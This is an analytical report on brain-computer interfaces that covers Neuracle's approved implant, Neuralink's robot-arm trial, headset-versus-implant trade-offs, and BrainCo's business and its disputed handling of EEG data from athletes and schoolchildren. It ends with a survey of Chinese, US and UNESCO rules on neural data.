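In March 2026, China's medical products regulator approved Neuracle's NEO-ONE SCI for people with paralysis in all four limbs after a spinal cord injury in the neck. Electrodes outside the dura detect the intention to move the hand, and an air-driven glove closes the hand around an object. 雷达财经's *手握脑机接口“全球首证”冲上市，博睿康距离盈利还有多远？* (2026) calls it the first BCI medical device to win approval anywhere. It would be more accurate to call it the first approved BCI implant, since American regulators authorised an EEG headset for stroke rehabilitation in 2021.

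Neuracle's system uses much less of the brain signal than systems that steer an arm, because it needs only two commands, to open and close one hand, and the patient's own arm brings the glove to the object. Electrodes that stay outside the membrane suit this simpler task. In the company's trial, every patient improved on a standard test of arm and hand function when using the device three, six and twelve months after surgery. Without the glove, 68.8 per cent had a significantly better grasp after six months than before surgery, and 81.3 per cent did after twelve.

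Those percentages match 11 and 13 patients out of 16, or the same proportions of a multiple of 16, so the trial was probably small. The improvement without the glove is more interesting because it suggests that practice with the device helps surviving nerve connections recover. 雷达财经 mentions no comparison group that did the same exercises without an implant, so the implant's effect can't be separated from that of the exercises. Neuracle had sold 13 of the devices and surgeons had implanted eight by the time of its September prospectus. Almost all the company's income in the first half of 2026 came from products that don't require brain surgery, mainly EEG systems.

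### Neuralink's robot arm

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, and one of them feeds himself with a robot arm, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The company works mainly on computer control and tests the arm in a separate study, *Control of Assistive Devices Via Brain-Computer Interface Technology (CONVOY)*. According to its registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the study explores whether people who already have the implant can use it to control assistive devices. The registration lists three participants, whom Neuralink invites itself. The study began in November 2024 and runs until May 2031.

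One participant, Alex, described his first sessions in Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*. Engineers worked on the robot's software and some of its hardware overnight, and the next morning it "worked 10 times better". His implant was the same on both days, so most of the improvement must have come from the changes to the robot, which shows that a better robot helps even a user with a very clear brain signal.

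The study aims for independent use in daily life. Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Patients Controlling Robotic Arms With Thoughts* (2026) describes a video Neuralink released on 24 April 2026 of participants controlling robot arms. Neuralink seems to have published no success rates or times for the arm. Its published figures are for cursor control, where one user reached 11.3 bits a second. Canny's *Roscommon man helps develop thought-controlled wheelchair after brain implant* reports that Eoin Egan, a London-based man with motor neurone disease, has been helping to develop a wheelchair as well.

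### Headsets and implants compared

Nobody seems to have tested a headset and an implant with the same robot, task and scoring. The closest matches are these:

| | Headsets | Implants |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Blurred activity of millions of neurons, mostly below 30 hertz | Activity of small areas up to about 200 hertz, or pulses of individual neurons |
| Control of a robot | 11 separate commands (Xi'an robot dog) | 7 degrees of freedom at once (arm in the 2013 experiment) |
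| Speed of selecting items on a screen | At most 5.3 bits a second (40-character speller) | 5.2 bits a second (NeuroXess), 11.3 (one Neuralink user) |
| Drinking with a robot arm | All 18 healthy users succeeded, choosing the mug by gaze | One paralysed user succeeded in 4 of 6 attempts (2012) |
| Time from intention to the robot's response | About 1 second (Xi'an robot dog) | No comparable figure |
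| Accuracy with the same set of robot commands | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| People tested | 151 in one experiment; mostly healthy people | 21 with Neuralink by January 2026, 3 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2025; people with severe disabilities |
| Main risks | Sore skin; flicker can trigger seizures in some people | Bleeding, infection, failing electrodes, further operations |

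The 18 headset users had help from an eye tracker and a learned policy, while the woman in 2012 steered the arm herself, so the drinking results don't show that headsets work better than implants.

A user of the 40-character speller conveys information about as fast as the NeuroXess patient moving a cursor, though the comparison is rough because the formulas for spelling and cursor control differ somewhat. But the speller depends on the user's gaze. An implant user can look anywhere and move at any moment, which matters more for driving a wheelchair than a few extra bits a second.

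### Which users and tasks suit each

Headsets suit short, supervised sessions in which mistakes do little harm, such as rehabilitation. Zhang (2026), in *Wuhan-developed non-invasive BCI platform helps brain tumor patient regain walking ability*, describes a 36-year-old woman with paralysis on her left side after surgery for a brain tumour. She wore an EEG cap and imagined stepping forward, and the signal triggered a motorised frame that moved her legs. After less than a month she could walk and climb stairs unaided. One patient's recovery cannot show how much the headset contributed, since people often regain movement after such an operation anyway. But the task suits a headset because it needs only one command, a therapist is present, and the patient can try again if the system misses a signal.

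Research is the other natural use for headsets, and it is the market BrainCo is selling to. A laboratory can test a new confirmation step or robot policy on 20 volunteers in two weeks, which would be impractical if each of them needed surgery. Headsets may also help people at home who only need to choose between a few objects or tasks, provided the robot does the rest and waits for a reliable confirmation.

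Implants make sense for people with severe, lasting paralysis of the arms who would use one for hours every day and need continuous control, such as for steering a wheelchair through a crowd or guiding a robotic arm around a plate of food. For them, a better signal may justify an operation and years of follow-up. Someone who can still move their eyes should compare an implant with an eye tracker first, because an eye tracker is cheaper than either kind of BCI and handles menus well. A healthy person who wants to direct a robot needs neither, since a gamepad is faster and stray thoughts can't trigger it.

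## BrainCo's business and its handling of brain data

Han Bicheng founded BrainCo in 2015 while a doctoral student at Harvard's Center for Brain Science. Several Chinese classmates from Harvard and MIT joined him. According to Beijing Review (2026), Han had to wash his hair about three times a day because of the gel used in their early experiments, a problem the company's solid gel electrode later solved.

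In 2016 the company took part in a 12-week programme at the Harvard Innovation Labs, which support students' start-ups, and it has advertised the connection ever since. *BrainCo*, an investigation published by the US news organisation Hunterbrook in September 2025, includes a statement from Harvard that the company broke the university's rules on the use of its name in 2019 and 2020. Han never completed his doctorate. When Hunterbrook asked about a reference to "Dr. Han" on BrainCo's website, the company deleted it and called it a single example.

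BrainCo started in Somerville, Massachusetts, and moved its headquarters to Hangzhou in 2018, after Hangzhou officials visited Han. The city reportedly offered tax breaks, rent subsidies and special funding. BrainCo still has the Somerville office, but Hunterbrook's reporters went there three times and found only a few people at work. The company is now one of Hangzhou's "six little dragons", a group of celebrated start-ups that includes the AI company DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree.

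### What the products read

BrainCo describes itself as a BCI company, but much of its range does not read the brain:

| Product | Signal from the person | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Headbands for attention, meditation and sleep | EEG, mostly from the forehead | Gives feedback on the wearer's state |
| Bionic hand | Largely EMG from the forearm | Moves five artificial fingers |
| Bionic leg | None from brain or muscle; sensors measure the leg's motion | Adjusts the knee to the wearer's walk |
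| Revo robot hands | None | Follow commands from a robot's computer |
| The platform | EEG | Sends commands to robots |

Disabled people who play the piano with the bionic hand control it by tensing muscles in the forearm, though 华夏时报's *不开颅，也能“读懂”大脑* (2026), a newspaper profile of the company, describes them as playing by thought alone. Han defended the broad use of the term in a 2019 interview, saying of muscle control and BCIs that "it's the same technology". The two share amplifiers and some algorithms but read different signals.

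Prosthetics seem to be the most established part of the business. 华夏时报 reports that BrainCo sells them for a fifth to a seventh of the price of imported equivalents. In 2025 Zhejiang province began a programme to fit more than 2,000 people with free smart prosthetics. BrainCo does business in 35 countries, and 30 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from abroad, though it has not disclosed the total.

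According to 华夏时报, the hand passed a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review in 2022, and the leg completed FDA registration in 2024 and received a billing code for Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Registration puts a device on the agency's list but does not mean the agency has found that it works well. A billing code lets a supplier submit a claim, without guaranteeing payment.

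BrainCo wants to help a million people with limb disabilities within five to ten years. Over ten years, that would mean 100,000 people a year, about 50 times the size of the Zhejiang programme. Li says 24 million people in China have limb impairments. Most of them have not lost a limb, so the market for artificial hands and legs is much smaller.

### From artificial hands to robots

A prosthetic hand and a robot hand need many of the same parts: small motors, light joints, touch sensors, and software that controls grip force. BrainCo could therefore sell its engineering to robot makers without improving how it reads signals from users. Unitree's published software lists BrainCo as a hardware supplier. Robot makers are also attractive customers because they may order hundreds of hands, while an amputee usually buys one and keeps it for years. BrainCo told Hunterbrook in 2025 that amputees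 were still its main market.

The platform brings BrainCo's EEG business into this trade. A robotics laboratory that buys it becomes a likely customer for a Revo hand or for BrainCo's equipment for recording robot training data, though it doesn't have to buy either, because the platform works with other makers' robots.

Investors may also be part of the reason. Yuan Shuai, a business commentator, told the news agency 财联社 that the stock market tends to compare makers of headsets and similar devices with makers of high-end wearables or rehabilitation equipment, which lowers their valuations. A company that supplies "embodied AI" invites comparison with more highly valued businesses. Some of BrainCo's backers already have an interest in robots. 财联社's *博睿康火速披露招股书 强脑科技今年初递表港交所* (2026) lists the electronics manufacturer Lingyi iTech, which owns about 5.9 per cent of BrainCo and works with it on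 robot hardware, and Lens Technology, which makes glass and other phone parts.

### Two billion yuan and an unpublished prospectus

In January 2026 BrainCo reportedly completed a financing round of about 2 billion yuan (roughly $280 million). The investment firms IDG Capital and Walden International co-led it. KrASIA's *BrainCo files for Hong Kong IPO* calls it the second-largest round in the industry's history, after one of Neuralink's.

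A few days later, the company filed confidentially to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. China Daily's *‘Hangzhou Six Tigers’ tech startup BrainCo said to file for Hong Kong* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who expected the sale to raise several hundred million dollars. BrainCo declined to comment. TechNode credits the same details to Bloomberg, so the reports share one set of sources.

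BrainCo does not seem to have published a prospectus since. 财联社 found neither a prospectus nor a hearing date in June, and 投资界's *一位生物女博士要敲钟了* (2026) still described the filing as confidential in September. In early November, the group's main Chinese company became a joint-stock company and raised its registered capital to 750 million yuan, according to DoNews's *强脑科技完成股份制改造* (2026). Chinese companies must take this form before offering shares to the public, so the change is consistent with preparations for a listing, but BrainCo has not listed yet.

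BrainCo's application to list in Hong Kong is now almost eleven months old. 财联社 calculates from the exchange's figures that a typical listing there takes five to six months from application to first trading day. The delay doesn't necessarily mean BrainCo is in trouble, since companies postpone listings for many reasons. But the process is confidential, so outsiders can't see the reason for the delay or the document that would show how much BrainCo earns from EEG products, how much from artificial limbs, and whether it makes a profit.

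Some machine-translated articles mistakenly use the name "BrainCo" for Neuracle, the maker of the approved implant. Neuracle's Chinese name is 博睿康, and BrainCo's is 强脑科技. Neuracle published a prospectus in June 2026. The revenue of 108 million yuan in 2025 and the loss of 230 million yuan that are sometimes attributed to BrainCo are Neuracle's.

Some of BrainCo's funding comes from the Chinese state. China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate, helped lead a $15 million round in 2017. The US Treasury put the conglomerate on a list of military-linked companies in 2021, and the Defense Department added it to a similar list in 2025. The Zhejiang Provincial Industry Fund has announced an investment of 200 million yuan in BrainCo. State funds back many Chinese technology companies, so these investments alone show little about how BrainCo behaves, but they matter more because of the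 data the company can collect.

### Headbands in the classroom

BrainCo's first product, the Focus headband, measured EEG at the forehead and turned it into an attention score. The company offered schools a version that let the teacher follow the scores on a display. Pupils at Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Zhejiang wore the headbands in class from 2018.

Pictures of the children spread in 2019 and caused an outcry in China and abroad. Many people objected to a machine that reports a daydreaming child to the teacher, and parents worried about where the recordings went. The local education bureau stopped the trial.

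According to The Next Web's *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery* (2026), BrainCo replied that schools had used the headbands in trials to help children learn more efficiently, and that it had not sold them to any public school. BrainCo also said that teachers saw only the class average, which they used to judge how interesting the lesson was. But each headband had a light on the front that changed colour with the wearer's supposed level of attention, so a teacher could look up and see which child was lagging.

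The pupils were also less able to refuse the headbands than adults who use them for meditation, because a seven-year-old can't easily opt out when the whole class is wearing one. This objection would hold even if BrainCo had deleted every recording at the end of the lesson.

Hunterbrook found a later contract in China's public procurement database. In 2023, BrainCo won an order to supply headbands for schoolchildren with special needs in Ningxia, a region where the government closely monitors the Muslim Hui minority. Hunterbrook may go too far in presenting this as the quiet return of classroom surveillance. The contract describes a "cognitive intervention system", and BrainCo sells attention training for children with attention deficit disorder, which is different from scoring a class during lessons. Hunterbrook doesn't report whether the children use the headbands in separate training sessions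 or who sees the results, which would settle the question.

### What happens to the recordings

Hunterbrook mainly investigated FocusCalm, a headband that BrainCo sells in the United States for $279.99. Athletes use it to practise staying calm. Riccardo Ceccarelli, an Italian sports doctor who trains people with it, named the tennis player Jannik Sinner and the skier Mikaela Shiffrin among its users. Hunterbrook concluded that BrainCo had probably collected brain data from elite athletes and schoolchildren.

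BrainCo denied Hunterbrook's report, calling it "unsubstantiated speculation", and threatened to hold Hunterbrook responsible for damage to its reputation. A spokesperson said all EEG data stays on the user's own phone or tablet and the app deletes it after each use. According to FocusCalm's current privacy policy, only calculated scores go to the company's servers, and nobody can reconstruct the EEG from them. Hunterbrook belongs to a group that also runs an investment fund, so it may have an interest in bad news about companies, but it stated that the fund held no positions related to the article.

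The evidence against BrainCo's denial varies a lot in strength:

- **The general privacy policy** is the most damaging. On its main website, BrainCo listed raw EEG among the personal data that its devices and apps collect. It also reserved the right to share aggregated information with its offices in other countries and with third parties.
- **Han's 2019 interview** is nearly as strong. He said that BrainCo had EEG data from more than 50,000 people, over 6,000 of them students in Latin America, and had used data from its own devices to train 90 per cent of its models. That was before FocusCalm, so it shows what the company used to do.
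- **Ceccarelli's statement** that every session goes to the cloud is ambiguous. A doctor looking at a client's results on a website might be seeing stored scores.
- **The 2020 patent application** describes a headband that exchanges information with cloud servers. Companies patent many things that they never build.
- **The instructions for app developers** prove little. They explain that the headband sends brain data to the developer's program every half second, but any headband has to send its data to an app, and the app can run on the user's own phone.

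It seems clear that BrainCo once gathered EEG data on a large scale, but unclear whether its FocusCalm app still does. A researcher could find out by measuring how much data the app uploads. One EEG channel recorded at 250 samples a second and 24 bits a sample produces about 2.7 megabytes an hour, while one score a second produces only a few kilobytes an hour. Even compressed, the recording would be larger than the scores, and encryption would not hide the difference. Hunterbrook does not report running this test.

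Hunterbrook also warns that the Chinese government could obtain the data, because the law lets the authorities demand information from companies in China on national security grounds. The warning is not based on any known case of BrainCo handing over data. BrainCo says it forbids customers to use its technology for military purposes, but it did not answer questions about its investors' and partners' military ties. *Brain Data Leak Out*, a post on the University of Groningen's psychology blog Mindwise, calls the affair a data leak, but the dispute is about what the company itself collects, and nobody has reported a leak.

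Two days after the investigation appeared, three Republican committee chairmen in Congress asked the US attorney general to investigate BrainCo. Their letter (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2025) cites Hunterbrook's article for the allegations, so it does not independently confirm them. It also quotes BrainCo's policy, under which the company collected personal information from "people under the age of 18". The Justice Department does not seem to have announced an investigation.

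In its announcements of the robot platform, BrainCo did not say where the software stores recordings or whether the company may use them. Both questions are worth asking before buying, because a cap with 32 positions records far more than a headband on the forehead, and BrainCo has a second product designed to turn operators' recordings into training data. The laboratory can also check whether the software still works when the computer is disconnected from the internet.

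### What EEG reveals about a person

How much this matters depends on what someone could learn from the recordings. One former BrainCo executive told Hunterbrook that the company collected little of value, and called the idea of getting meaningful brain waves from a few sensors "pseudoscience-y". But Nita Farahany, a Duke University law professor who has written a book on brain data, argues that AI can now find a signal in data that used to look like noise, including in old recordings.

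Reading private thoughts is the least pressing concern at present. The decoder in EEG-Graspbot was barely better than chance at identifying which of three fruits a person was picturing, even though the person was cooperating. In Meta's *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy et al., 2025), volunteers typed sentences while a neural network predicted the letters from their brain activity. It got about two thirds of the characters wrong with EEG and about one third wrong with a room-sized magnetic scanner. The volunteers were also moving their fingers, which produces a much clearer signal than silent thought.

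EEG is better at showing a person's general state. It distinguishes sleep from waking and one stage of sleep from another, which is why sleep clinics use it. It can also show drowsiness, the effect of sedatives and signs of epilepsy. A company with a few hours of someone's recordings could therefore learn something about their health without looking for it.

An algorithm can also detect some personal characteristics in EEG that a doctor cannot see. In *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* (2018), Van Putten, Olbrich and Arns trained a network that identified a person's sex from EEG about 80 per cent of the time. In *CEREBRE* (2016), Ruiz-Blondet and colleagues showed 50 people a series of pictures and identified each person from their brain responses alone, without error. Identifying one person among a thousand would be harder, and the method needs an earlier recording of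 the same person for comparison. But the result means that removing the names from a collection of EEG does not make it permanently anonymous.

Recognition is harder to hide than thought because a brain response called the P300 appears when something stands out to a person. A program that controls the screen can flash a set of pictures and detect which one produces the response. Martinovic and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested this by showing digits, bank logos, faces and maps to 28 students wearing a cheap consumer headset. The EEG data reduced uncertainty about the students' private information by about 15 to 40 per cent. For one digit of a PIN, that would be like narrowing ten possibilities to between four and seven. The attack is weak, but it can go unnoticed by the wearer, and software for directing robots also flashes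 pictures while recording EEG.

BrainCo claims that its headbands measure attention, which is harder than it sounds. Many attention scores compare slow theta waves (4 to 8 hertz) with faster beta waves. Arns, Conners and Kraemer (2013) pooled the studies that had used this ratio in children with attention deficit disorder and concluded that it could not reliably diagnose the disorder, because too many children with and without it had similar values. BrainCo has not published its formula. If the formula includes beta waves, a frown could raise the score, because the brow muscles directly beneath the sensor produce signals in the same frequency range.

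An inaccurate attention score can harm a child as much as an accurate one, because a teacher who believes the child daydreamed for half the lesson will blame the child whether or not the headband measured anything. The doubts about BrainCo's technology therefore don't reduce the privacy concerns in classrooms, although they do suggest the data would be less useful to a spy.

### China's plan, standard and ethics guidance

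China treats BCIs mainly as an industry to build. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other government departments jointly issued a plan with 17 measures. *Bioneural Frankenstein*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, summarises the plan from the People's Daily. By 2027, China is to make breakthroughs in key technologies, bring its electrodes, chips and complete products up to international level, and have two or three industrial clusters. By 2030, it is to have two or three companies with global influence, and BrainCo is an obvious candidate to be one of them.

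The plan covers manufacturing and consumer products as well as health care, so a platform for robot laboratories fits well within it. 经济日报's *脑机接口正在加速闯关* (2026) reports that the current five-year plan also lists BCIs as a new source of economic growth. These documents offer companies support but set no limits on what BrainCo may do with a recording.

A standard for medical devices that use BCIs took effect on 1 January 2026. Dawn's *Brain-computer interface technology sees broader application, benefiting patients* (2026), a reprint from People's Daily Online, describes it as China's first. It defines terms for signals, decoding and clinical uses so that doctors, engineers and regulators use them consistently. It sets no minimum accuracy and no rules on data. The standard does not apply to BrainCo's product because the company markets it as an "AI R&D Platform".

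In February 2024, a subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee published guidelines for BCI research, with or without surgery. Under the guidelines, researchers should obtain informed consent, protect participants' privacy and give priority to restoring lost abilities. The condition is stricter for products that regulate attention or sleep in healthy people, which should have a clear benefit and be subject to strict rules. A classroom headband would have had difficulty meeting that condition. The guidelines carry no penalties, but separate rules in force since December 2023 require universities and companies to have an ethics committee review research on human participants.

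China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law provides the strongest formal protection for brain data, though it does not prevent the state from demanding that data. It requires separate consent for sensitive information, which includes health data, biometric data and anything about a child under 14. The law does not mention EEG, but its definition covers any information whose misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety, and a brain recording linked to a named person would be hard to exclude.

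### American laws and UNESCO

The United States has no federal law specifically on brain data. At least four states have added it to their privacy laws:

- **Colorado** made neural data a type of sensitive data in 2024, but only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. An attention score would probably fall outside.
- **California** has had no such condition since its amendment took effect in January 2025. Consumers can tell a company to limit its use of their neural data.
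- **Montana** extended its law on genetic data to neurotechnology in October 2025.
- **Connecticut** has required consent since July 2026. Its definition covers only the central nervous system, so it would include EEG but not the nerves in the arm, which California and Colorado also cover.

These laws would apply more readily to FocusCalm, which BrainCo sells directly to consumers, than to the platform. They exempt much research that follows the federal rules for human participants. Those rules require consent and an ethics review, so a volunteer at an American university still has protection.

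The congressional letter mentions two other federal powers. A Justice Department programme from 2025 restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China and some other countries. The Federal Trade Commission has authority over companies that mislead consumers about privacy, so it could act if BrainCo promised to delete EEG data and didn't.

UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers all devices, from those used in research to those in everyday use, and calls for explicit consent. It advises against using neurotechnology on children, except for treatment, or to monitor employees' productivity. Governments can choose whether to follow it.

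For a research headset that is not a medical device, the rules come out like this:

| Rule | Does it cover the platform? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| China's BCI industry plan | Yes, as a product to promote | Sets targets for government |
| China's medical-device standard | No | Defines terms only |
| China's BCI ethics guidelines | Yes, in research | No |
| China's ethics review rules | Yes, if people take part in research | Yes |
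| China's personal information law | Yes, if the recording can be traced to a person | Yes |
| US state laws on neural data | Partly; much research is exempt | Yes |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes | No |

The least protected user may be an engineer at an American robotics company who wears the headset at work. The privacy laws of Colorado and Connecticut don't cover people acting as employees. The federal rules on human participants mostly apply to government-funded research, so a private company testing a robot on its own staff may not need an ethics review. If the employer wants to keep the recordings to train its robots, the engineer's main protection is the employment contract.
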